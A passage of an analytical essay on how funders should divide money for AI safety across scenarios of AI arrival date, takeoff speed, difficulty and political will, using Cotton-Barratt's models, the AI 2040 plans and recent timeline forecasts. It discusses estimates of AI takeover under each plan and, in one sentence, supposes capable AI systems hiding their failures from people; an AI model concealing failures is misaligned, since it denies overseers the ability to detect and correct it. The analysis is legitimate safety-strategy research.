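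Under logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent adds the same chance of success whether the total has reached 1,000 years or 10,000. The date at which the field needs a solution therefore drops out of the calculation. What remains is h(X), the work done on the problem so far, because one more unit raises a small total by a larger percentage:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)].

Suppose researchers have so far put 50 years of work into AI-soon and 150 into AI-later. One more year raises the AI-soon total by 2 per cent, which amounts to 20 extra years by the time that total reaches 1,000. A year spent on AI-later raises its total by only 0.67 per cent, but that amounts to 67 extra years by the time the total reaches 10,000. Because work on AI-later has longer to multiply, the advantage of AI-soon falls from tenfold to threefold. This model omits the relevance factor, presumably because people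 would do most of the resulting work later, with a clearer view of the problem.

Cotton-Barratt thought these assumptions were probably unrealistic and too favourable to AI-later. Growth may level off long before the field needs a solution, and some of it may be unrelated to past work. The model also treats the two problems as independent, although work on one may well stimulate work on the other. He was unsure which scenario that simplification favours.

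### The researchers' estimates

To see which way the models lean, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the four ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Odds, p(S)/p(L) | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work so far, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

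With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work therefore does about three times as much good on AI-soon as on AI-later, even though the odds are more than four to one against AI-soon. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on AI-later about one and a half times as valuable as work on AI-soon.

The models give different estimates of how much relevant work a year of effort today eventually produces. At the median odds and totals, AI-later is the better target if a year spent on it produces more than 0.22 × 10 = 2.2 times as much relevant work as a year spent on AI-soon. That multiple is 0.67 in the direct-work model and 3.3 in the growth model. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The break-even point is also between them, so we can't tell from the medians alone which target is better.

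The individual estimates span a much wider range. In the direct-work model, the lowest estimates give 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.12, which would make work on AI-later about eight times as valuable as work on AI-soon. The highest give 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153 in favour of AI-soon. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17.

These limits probably exaggerate the disagreement, because one person would have to hold every extreme view at once to reach them. Pairing each relevance estimate with each estimate of total work gives 25 combinations. In the direct-work model, 19 of these favour AI-soon at the median odds and 17 at the lowest odds. In the growth model, only two of the five estimates of past work favour AI-soon at the median odds.

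This small sample is enough to show that a preference for AI-soon doesn't require eccentric beliefs, and that people who had thought about the subject differed twentyfold over the ratio of total work, but it can't establish the right values. All the estimates came from one institute, whose staff may have shared assumptions that outsiders would reject. The eight estimates of the odds followed a discussion, so they are probably closer together than eight independent estimates would be. Cotton-Barratt lists the answers to each question separately, so readers can't tell whether the people who thought AI-soon likely also thought it neglected. One answer can also change a median of five considerably. If the person who answered 10 for total work had said 5, the result would have fallen from 3.3 to 1.65. The estimates of the odds are also out of date, because forecasters now expect human-level AI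 much earlier than they did in 2015.

### Averages of uncertain ratios

Asking people for ratios creates a further difficulty because, as Cotton-Barratt says in a footnote, what matters is the ratio of the expected values, not the expected value of the ratio. Suppose there are two equally plausible theories of how AI will develop. If one is right, a year of work is worth 4 on AI-soon and 1 on AI-later, and if the other is right, the values are reversed. Both kinds of work then have an expected value of 2.5. But the ratio of AI-soon to AI-later is either 4 or 1/4, which averages about 2.1, and so does the ratio of AI-later to AI-soon. A funder who averaged the ratios could therefore conclude that either kind of work is about twice as good as the other, depending on which ratio they used.

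The same problem affects the estimates of total work. The value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/r, so a funder needs the average of 1/r. If r is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the average of 1/r is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 0.56. The average of r is 5, and 1/5 is 0.2. Using the average of r would understate the value of the extra unit almost threefold, because most of that value comes from the case where hardly anybody else works on the problem.

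This probably weakens the case for AI-soon, since the size of the field over 70 years is harder to predict than its size over 20. If r(S) is certain to be 1 and r(L) is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the ratio of the average totals is 5. But 1/r(L) averages 0.56, so the correct ratio is 1/0.56, or 1.8. Any researcher who had average totals in mind when answering 10 should have given a lower number.

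Multiplying averages can also mislead if the factors are linked. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the forum writer finm (2024) imagines a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. An hour's attempt is worth less than $1, but multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about a half) gives about $250.

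A milder version of this problem could arise in the 2015 model. If AI uses a familiar architecture, today's work will be more relevant, but more people will probably have joined the work because they could see what was coming. Multiplying the average relevance by the average of 1/r would then overstate the value of extra work. The grant project promised a joint probability distribution, which would avoid this error.

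### What Cotton-Barratt concluded

Cotton-Barratt drew four conclusions from the models. He was most confident that work on the two scenarios is of similar value, meaning that neither is better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one scenario is therefore often better than a typical one in the other, and both scenarios deserve a funder's attention. The medians comfortably support the claim of similar value, although the upper extreme of 153 would be an advantage of two orders of magnitude.

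He also concluded that work on AI-later is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people should design it for that purpose. In the invented example above, a year aimed at AI-later leads to 67 extra years if growth takes hold and at most one if it doesn't. He found it less clear how this growth effect compares with direct work on AI-soon. That comparison would also need the ratio between past work on AI-later and total work on AI-soon, for which he collected no estimates.

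He suggested more tentatively that the field should focus more on AI-soon, because he thought the models showed only a serious possibility that it was the better target. Finally, he wanted more work on the parameters, which hardly anyone had studied. Replacing one person's estimates with another's could turn a definite preference for AI-soon into one for AI-later.

Because explicit models can be brittle, Cotton-Barratt also asked which scenario people would neglect if they followed their instincts. People prefer close, concrete problems, which draws them towards AI-soon, but they also hate looking silly. Someone might reasonably give AI-soon a probability of 1 per cent, and in most of the other 99 per cent of cases the chance will seem in hindsight to have been almost zero. It is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look wasted afterwards. Cotton-Barratt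 guessed that the fear of looking silly was stronger, so people would neglect AI-soon. This fits the direct-work model, but he offered no data for his guess.

The appendix ends with a warning that these results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. With isoelastic returns, the tenfold difference in total work contributes a factor of 10^η instead of 10. If η is 0.7, the direct-work result falls from 3.3 to about 1.7, and with square-root returns (η = 0.5) it falls to 1.04, so the advantage of AI-soon almost disappears. The growth model's result shifts further towards AI-later, because when η is below 1, a 1 per cent increase is worth more on a large total than on a small one. With square-root returns, it drops from 0.66 to about 0.21. Wagner-Döbler's square-root finding for young fields would therefore remove the case for AI-soon, if it carried over to risk reduction.

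### The value of success, and of money

In the 2015 models, averting a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever it would have happened. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, drops that assumption. Like those models, it treats early scenarios as more neglected. But it multiplies any reduction in the risk of AI takeover by the expected value of a future without takeover, which may depend on when advanced AI arrives.

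The note compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two researchers estimated the chance of avoiding failures other than takeover in each scenario, such as a tiny group seizing control of the world's resources or society committing itself too early to the wrong values. A future without takeover is 29 per cent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by one researcher's estimates, and 54 per cent more valuable by the other's. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

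The dates differ from Cotton-Barratt's, but a correction of that size would only lower his 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6. The direction of the correction is also uncertain, because the two researchers admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on the shortest timeline.

The note's distinction between people and money matters more to a funder. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI comes very soon. But a field with little time left can't easily train newcomers or build organisations, so it would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars well. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

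Cotton-Barratt's ratio doesn't capture this, because it compares units of work without accounting for what each unit costs. If a dollar buys only a third as much useful work on AI-soon as on AI-later, the threefold advantage disappears. So a researcher and a donor could agree on the probabilities and the returns function and still be right to favour different scenarios.

### Fast and slow takeoff

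A year before the two-scenario model, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) applied similar reasoning to AI takeoff in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*. Takeoff is the period between near-human-level AI and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. It might last years or decades, or only days to months.

In a slow takeoff, safety researchers would know much more about the systems they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much work as the field had done before. A fast takeoff would leave little time to study the systems or for public concern to bring in more work, so the outcome would depend much more on earlier work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that safety research should generally focus on fast takeoff, where an extra unit of work is likely to have a much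 larger effect. If a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much total work, the 1/z rule favours research on fast takeoff as long as a fast takeoff is at least a hundredth as likely as a slow one.

They also thought that people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they can, which can conflict with planning for a fast one. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain and would probably be hard to understand and control. Anyone who assumes a fast takeoff should oppose it. But a system that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, so neuromorphic AI might be the better choice overall. A technical researcher can reasonably assume a fast takeoff because her work hardly changes the odds, but someone choosing a strategy for the field can't, because that choice may change them. The formula v(X) = p(X) × m(X) has the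 same limit because it treats p(X) as fixed.

In 2017 a commenter asked whether the argument for focusing on fast takeoff depends on how likely success is in each scenario. If a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless and a slow one could go either way, an S-shaped success curve might make slow takeoff the better target, even though it will receive far more work.

Someone, probably Cotton-Barratt, replied the same day, agreeing that this calls for an adjustment but expecting it to be modest. Nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem is, so people should spread their probabilities over a broad range of difficulty. An S-shaped curve is then plausible only if resources are plotted on a logarithmic scale, and on such a curve a unit of work probably achieves more towards the left than in the middle. Expecting an S-shape on an ordinary scale would require a very good understanding of the problem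 and good reason to trust that understanding.

A formula from Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) makes it possible to put numbers on this exchange. The paper asks how much effort can improve the odds of a very good long-term future. It assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success, which are ln(P/(1 − P)) for a probability P, by a fixed amount α. The gain in probability is then

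α × P(1 − P),

which is largest when P is 50 per cent.

Suppose the chance of success is 2 per cent in a fast takeoff and 50 per cent in a slow one. P(1 − P) is then 0.0196 in the fast case and 0.25 in the slow one, so if α is the same in both, a unit of work does about 13 times as much good in the slow takeoff, which is the commenter's point. But if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, α is proportional to 1/z. If the slow takeoff has a hundred times as much work, α is a hundred times smaller there, and a unit of work does about eight times as much good in the fast takeoff. Work would then do more good in the slow takeoff only if the chance of success in the fast one were below about a quarter of 1 per cent.

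Uncertainty about the true chance of success also lowers the expected value of P(1 − P). Forethought shows that, for a given average chance, the reduction equals the variance of the possible chances. Suppose the 50 per cent for a slow takeoff means that the problem is either easy, with a 98 per cent chance of success, or hard, with a 2 per cent chance, and nobody knows which. P(1 − P) is then 0.0196 in both cases, the same as in the fast takeoff, and the slow takeoff loses its thirteenfold advantage. The commenter's argument therefore holds only if the true chance of success in a slow takeoff is far from both 0 and 100 per cent, and a 50 per cent estimate that merely reflects ignorance about the difficulty doesn't show that it is.

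## Comparing several programmes across several scenarios

In the 2015 model, each unit of work has a single scenario as its target. Most programmes help in several scenarios, though by different amounts. To compare them, a funder can estimate what one more unit of resources would do in each scenario, multiply each result by the scenario's probability and add them up:

v = sum over scenarios of (p × k × n / r).

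As before, p is the scenario's probability, n is the relevance factor and r is the total relevant work by the time somebody needs the solution. The new factor, k, is the risk removed each time total resources grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). If k is 2 percentage points, doubling total resources removes 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4 points.

This formula extends the 2015 model. Cotton-Barratt compared two risks at a time, and his appendix included a constant for how widely each problem's difficulty might range. Here k replaces that constant and also reflects how much risk a solution would remove. With the earlier box from $1 million to $10 billion, if a solution would remove 18.4 points of risk, k is 18.4 / ln(10,000), or about 2.

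### Three programmes and two scenarios

In the invented example below, advanced AI arrives early in the short scenario and decades later in the long one. The last column shows how many percentage points of risk the next $1 million would remove if that scenario occurred.

| Programme | Scenario | k (points) | n | r ($m) | k × n / r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Short | 2 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.00160 |
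| Research | Long | 2 | 0.4 | 8,000 | 0.00010 |
| Training | Short | 2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.00020 |
| Training | Long | 2 | 2.0 | 8,000 | 0.00050 |
| Policy | Short | 1 | 0.5 | 400 | 0.00125 |
| Policy | Long | 1 | 0.3 | 2,000 | 0.00015 |

Training has the same k and r as research because the people it produces go on to do research. In the short scenario, few of them finish in time, but in the long one each dollar eventually leads to two dollars' worth of relevant work. Cotton-Barratt defines n as a share, so a value above 1 stretches his definition by including the growth effect that he modelled separately. Policy addresses a smaller part of the risk than research does, but receives much less money.

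If the short scenario has a probability of 40 per cent, the next $1 million for research removes 0.4 × 0.0016 + 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00070 points. That is a seven-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The ranking changes with the probability:

| Chance of the short scenario | Research | Training | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00025 | 0.00047 | 0.00026 |
| 22% | 0.00043 | 0.00043 | 0.00039 |
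| 40% | 0.00070 | 0.00038 | 0.00059 |
| 70% | 0.00115 | 0.00029 | 0.00092 |

Research is worth more than training once the probability of the short scenario exceeds about 22 per cent. At 40 per cent, more than nine-tenths of research's value comes from the short scenario, even though the long one is more likely, so a funder who chooses research on these figures is betting on early AI.

### Equal marginal values

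Policy never ranks first in this example, whatever the probability, but it should still receive money from a large enough budget because each extra dollar for research achieves less as research spending grows. At a 40 per cent chance of the short scenario, each extra research dollar adds 80 cents of relevant work to the short total and 40 cents to the long one. After another $260 million, those totals are $1,208 million and $8,104 million, and the next $1 million for research removes 0.00059 points, the same as for policy. Beyond that point, the funder should divide her money so that an extra $1 million removes the same number of points in either programme.

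A funder should divide her money so that the last dollar does equal good in every programme she funds, and the first dollar to any other programme would do no more. Otherwise she could do more good by moving a dollar. With $500 million, she should give about $413 million to research and $87 million to policy, at which point another $1 million to either would add 0.00054 points. Training gets nothing until research has received nearly $2 billion more and policy nearly $1 billion.

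A donor with only $1 million should give all of it to research, because that amount barely lowers research's marginal return. Diminishing returns are a reason for the whole field or a very large funder to spread money across programmes, but not for a small donor to split her gift.

Getting the split exactly right also makes little difference here, because the two programmes are close in value over the range where the funder has to choose between them. The best division of the $500 million removes 0.302 points of risk. Giving it all to research removes 0.299, only 1 per cent less, while giving it all to policy removes 0.238.

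The same rule applies to choosing where resources should come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research (work that makes its models stronger), safety research and paying customers. Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or capability research, and a regulator should take it from whichever source gives the larger reduction in risk per unit of service customers lose.

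Slowing capability research has a serious drawback if customers are waiting to use its computing power once it ends. In Gan's baseline, capability research is the better source of computing power only if customers would get less than 63.5 per cent of the company's total when the research ends. But each further unit taken from customers hurts them more, because they have less left. If the regulator lets them lose three times as much service as in the baseline, capability research becomes the better source however much computing power they could use later.

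Gan's simulations also suggest that the exact mix may not matter much. In the baseline, well-timed funding from customers alone comes within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also slows capability research. The scenario rests on judgements about risk, so these results illustrate the rule but do not establish which source a real regulator should use.

### Value across scenarios

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to prioritise investments that provide value across scenarios. This is good advice if it means counting the benefits in every scenario, as the formula does, but worse advice if it means choosing the programme with the best worst case. In the example, training has the best worst case because it removes at least 0.00020 points per $1 million, compared with at least 0.00015 for policy and 0.00010 for research.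 Yet at a 40 per cent chance of the short scenario, training has the lowest expected value of the three.

According to the same publication, many preparations may not mature in time under the shortest timelines. Training therefore has low relevance in the short scenario.

Cotton-Barratt warned that work for early AI might do harm if AI comes late, and the formula can include this harm. Suppose some policy work does such harm, so that its n in the long scenario is −0.3 instead of 0.3. At a 40 per cent chance of the short scenario, its value falls from 0.00059 to 0.00041. It is still worth funding, but it is now only slightly more valuable than training.

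### Scenarios of difficulty

Scenarios can differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, as well as in timing. Some work is most useful if it is fairly easy, and some if it is extremely hard. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes a company called Magma that doesn't know which is true. This uncertainty makes attempts at an immediate shutdown of AI development less appealing to Magma, because they are most promising if safety is very difficult.

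Forethought's log-odds formula shows how large this effect could be, and that the effect applies to research too. In the formula, the benefit of a unit of research is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. A permanent halt would remove the whole remaining risk, 1 − P. The figures below are invented.

| Difficulty | P | Research: P(1 − P) | Risk removed by a permanent halt |
|---|---|---|---|
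| Easy | 98% | 0.02 | 2 points |
| Moderate | 50% | 0.25 | 50 points |
| Hard | 2% | 0.02 | 98 points |

If all three cases are equally likely, a halt removes 50 points on average, about half of what it would remove if the problem were certainly hard. Research also loses more than half of the value it would have if the problem were certainly moderate, because its average P(1 − P) is only about 0.10. Uncertainty about difficulty therefore makes the case for a halt weaker than it would be if the problem were known to be hard, but it doesn't automatically favour research. A funder would need to compare the costs of both and consider that a halt might not last.

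People who have studied the same scenarios in detail still disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. In its main scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by a decade. In one of several alternatives, Plan C, the leading AI company gives up part of its lead to work on safety. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the six *AI 2040* authors' estimates of the chance that AI systems with unintended goals would take over under Plan C. Two said roughly 70 per cent, two about 50, one about a third and one 20. Because they were judging the same plan, much of this spread probably comes from different views of how hard the safety problem is.

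Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave one of the 70 per cent estimates, describes "a whole spectrum of views" in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks a few extra months of work would probably not be enough, and even a decade probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He thinks a very large number of trustworthy AI researchers could plausibly finish the work in a few years. The answer therefore also affects r, because the amount of work people and machines can do before the deadline depends on whether they can get that far safely.

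### Scenarios of political will

The amount of safety work will also depend on how much governments and companies are willing to give up for it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the international slowdown, Plan A, but does not predict it. Hamamoto reports estimates for Plan A and its alternatives. The chances of avoiding a takeover are median estimates from Eli Lifland, one of the authors, assuming somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. The odds of each plan happening are ranges across five authors.

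| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI projects to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

These are rough judgements, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. The numbers in 80,000 Hours differ slightly, with a 5 to 20 per cent chance of Plan A or something like it.

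The total amount of safety work differs far more between plans than the chance of success does. Hamamoto reports 200 researcher-years under Plan D and one million under Plan A. If those were the totals, then under the 1/z rule an extra researcher-year would have 5,000 times as much leverage under Plan D. The true ratio is probably smaller, because work from before the race also counts. If researchers had already done 5,000 researcher-years of relevant work before the race, the totals would be 5,200 and 1,005,000, and the ratio would fall to about 190.

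That is still a very large advantage, and Plan D is also more likely. A technical researcher should therefore usually plan for a world with little political will. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors explains that the accompanying alignment roadmap already takes the perspective of Plan C, which allows much less time than Plan A. The main reason not to plan for little political will would be that companies in a race ignore safety results, which would make n or k very small under Plan D.

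Policy work can also change the probabilities of the scenarios, an effect the formula leaves out. By Lifland's medians, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk of takeover by 0.01 × (72 − 25) = 0.47 points, while moving it from Plan D to Plan C would reduce the risk by only 0.15 points. In the earlier example, with a 40 per cent chance of the short scenario, removing 0.47 points through research would cost about $860 million. A campaign that could move one percentage point from Plan D to Plan A for less than that would be the better investment.

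The benefit depends heavily on whose estimates the funder uses. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at 10 per cent, while Ryan Greenblatt put it at 55 per cent. All the reported estimates for Plan A lay between 70 and 81 per cent. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A therefore raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by at least 0.60 points on Kokotajlo's estimate and at most 0.26 points on Greenblatt's.

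A commenter on *AI 2040* argues that the current bottleneck is political will, not research. In this model, that means an extra dollar does more good by changing p than by raising the chance of success within a scenario. Changing p could bring a large benefit, but the cost is hard to judge. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the safety community's view of AI by 2028. The reader thinks most politicians see AI and relations with China as separate issues. If so, Plan A would need a much larger change in attitudes than a plan based on domestic regulation, and a campaign for it would probably cost more per point of probability.

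Political will and difficulty may also be correlated. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the problem is hard and a 30 per cent chance of strong political will. If these are independent, the chance of both is 15 per cent. If governments act only after alarming failures, and such failures occur only when the problem is hard, the chance of both is 30 per cent. A programme that helps only when both hold would then be worth twice as much as under independence. But Kokotajlo points out that capable AI systems might hide their failures until it is too late. In that case, a hard problem could look easy, and the correlation might be weak or even negative.

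### How many scenarios to use

Each additional scenario requires more inputs. Two arrival dates, three levels of difficulty and five plans make 30 scenarios. A funder who compares three programmes across them needs 270 values of k, n and r, plus 29 probabilities, and most of those numbers would be guesses.

A funder can leave out any distinction between scenarios that would not change what she funds. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* argues for covering the main branches first, because they are the most probable, and adding finer branches later. It cites work by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that sets out the conditions for success in each of four scenarios.

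According to that post, Barnett and Scher prefer a strategy called "Off Switch and Halt", which depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. Counting conditions is a useful check but a poor substitute for estimating how likely they are to hold. If the conditions are independent, a plan with two that each have a 30 per cent chance of holding succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while a plan with four at 80 per cent each succeeds 41 per cent of the time. A funder also needs to know how much her money would improve those chances, since a plan that is likely to succeed anyway may benefit little from it.

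### Programmes that complement or replace each other

The formula values each programme separately, but the value of one programme can depend on another. Suppose a safety technique would remove 20 points of risk if researchers found it and policymakers got companies to adopt it. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery and a 40 per cent chance of adoption, the expected reduction is 20 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4 points. Raising the chance of discovery by one percentage point adds 0.08 points. If policy work first raised the chance of adoption to 60 per cent, the same progress in research would add 0.12 points. Research and policy are complements because more of one makes the other more valuable.

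A funder can miss a good opportunity when programmes are complements. If the chances of discovery and adoption are both zero, extra money for either one alone achieves nothing, even though funding both might be very worthwhile. The rule of equal marginal values does not reveal this, because it covers only small changes to one programme at a time, so the funder also has to consider larger increases to several programmes together.

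Work on verifying an international AI agreement is probably more valuable in some scenarios than in others. In Hamamoto's account of Plan C, a deal between the United States and China fails because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. Devices that let each side check the other's data centres without exposing secrets could make diplomacy more productive, but they would do much less good if there were no interest in a deal. In 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo encourages people who understand hardware to develop such devices now, which makes sense if the work takes longer than a political opportunity is likely to last.

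Other programmes are substitutes. Suppose either of two independent techniques could prevent the same disaster on its own. If the first has a 40 per cent chance of working, improving the second helps only in the remaining 60 per cent of cases. If that chance rises to 60 per cent, improving the second helps in only 40 per cent of cases, so the value of improving it falls by a third. Research and training are also substitutes in the worked example because they add to the same total. Giving research $260 million lowers the value of the next $1 million for training from 0.00038 to 0.00036 points.

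Slowing capability research and adding computing power for safety can be complements in one respect and substitutes in another. In Gan's model, a slowdown gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, so a given flow of safety work achieves more. The slowdown also prolongs exposure to existing systems. But when much safety progress would happen without dedicated computing power, a slowdown benefits from that progress, while extra computing power for safety adds relatively little.

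Logarithmic returns already allow for mild complementarity. If the amount of research is proportional to the square root of the product of staff and computing power, the logarithm turns this product into a sum, ½ ln(staff) + ½ ln(computing power), so the risk removed by extra staff does not depend on the amount of computing power. The formula needs a correction when the complementarity is stronger, for example when each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power and any surplus lies idle.

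### Other funders' reactions

A gift can change what other people give. Cotton-Barratt assumed that it doesn't, and thought this was roughly right. He expected other funding to stay the same in the very short term. In the medium term, he thought a gift might attract money by showing that an area is worthwhile, and in the long term it might drive money away because the best opportunities would be gone. The timing of funding matters as well as the final amount, since money that arrives earlier can produce results for longer.

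Suppose each dollar the donor gives to research leads another funder to withdraw 50 cents from it. If the other funder moves that money to policy, the donor's $1 million has the effect of giving $500,000 to each programme and removes 0.5 × 0.00070 + 0.5 × 0.00059 = 0.00065 points, so little changes. If the other funder spends it outside AI safety, the donor's gift removes only 0.00035 points, and policy would have been a better choice. Policy also overtakes research if each dollar given to policy attracts about 19 cents from outside the field. If those 19 cents came out of research instead, they would do slightly less good in policy than they had done in research.

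In the extreme case, where other large funders shared all her estimates and always moved their money until marginal values were equal, her choice of programme would make no difference because they would offset it. She could improve the overall allocation only where they judged the programmes differently, or where they were unable or unwilling to give.

Funders can also overshoot if they don't tell each other what they are giving. In the worked example, another $260 million would lower the marginal value of research to that of policy. If two funders both follow the rule and each give research $260 million, without counting the other's contribution, the last $1 million removes only 0.00051 points, when it could have removed 0.00059 in policy.

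### Limits on hiring

Extra money may also fail to produce more work. Cotton-Barratt noted that a project needs both funding and people willing to work on the problem, and that labour is the less flexible of the two. When few people are willing, part of a larger budget only raises pay.

Suppose hiring 1 per cent more researchers requires paying all of them 1 per cent more. Spending then has to rise by about 2 per cent to buy 1 per cent more work, which halves the value of an extra research dollar from 0.00070 to 0.00035. If the other programmes can expand without raising pay, research falls from first to last in the ranking.

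The benefit of a new hire also depends on where the person comes from. If a research grant is used to hire someone away from equally well-funded policy work and nobody replaces her, the gain is 0.00070 − 0.00059 = 0.00011 points per $1 million of work, less than a sixth of the apparent benefit. Hiring from outside AI safety avoids this loss, and training makes such hiring easier by enlarging the pool of candidates.

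Over a long period, higher pay and better prospects should attract more people, so hiring limits probably matter most if AI arrives soon. In the example, most of the value of research also comes from that short scenario. If hiring limits halve the effect of research spending in the short scenario only, research is worth 0.4 × 0.0008 + 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00038 points, the same as training.

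## What forecasts, budgets and staff counts say about the inputs

The worked example used invented inputs. A real funder would have to estimate them, and she can learn the most about the scenario probabilities, p, and the total relevant work, r. Forecasters publish probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI, and several changed their minds in November 2026. She can estimate r from funders' budgets and a few staff counts, but AI systems may end up doing much of the work.

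### When advanced AI might arrive

The AI Futures Project defines most of its milestones by what an AI company would prefer. A company with an automated coder would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If it had a superhuman AI researcher, it would rather rely on that alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The most demanding milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which does virtually every task better than top human experts and could automate all white-collar work.

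In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

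The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), got a very different answer. Its panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century, is 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be graded.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in 2026 |
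|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | November |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI | Median 2050 | April–May |

One group gives roughly even odds of arrival before 2028, and the other reaches even odds more than twenty years later. Their definitions don't explain the gap. The institute's panel, which gave the later date, was asked about AI that outperforms a top-tenth expert on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Apart from the cost limit, that is an easier test than the other group's, which requires beating top experts at virtually everything.

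Timing explains some of the gap, since the panel answered about six months before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. But the two groups already disagreed in the spring. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had just moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. For both forecasts to be right, AI would have to replace the software engineers at a leading AI company in 2028 and then take another two decades to reach the panel's standard.

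A funder also has to check what each forecast assumes. The AI Futures Project's probabilities assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but p in the model should cover every possibility. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past 2027, a 50 per cent forecast becomes 40 per cent. A forecast that doesn't define its milestone is even less useful. Lee's example is the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is "AGI 2027".

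### What moved the forecasts

The new evidence came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. Based on scores on well-specified tests, they concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of it.

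Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The November update extrapolates from several starting points:

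| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste (judgement about which ideas to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |

These dates are close together, but the methods behind them aren't independent because they rely heavily on information from the same company. Outsiders also can't check the key evidence, which Mother Jones reports Anthropic redacted as proprietary. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw nothing that would stop the acceleration, but readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

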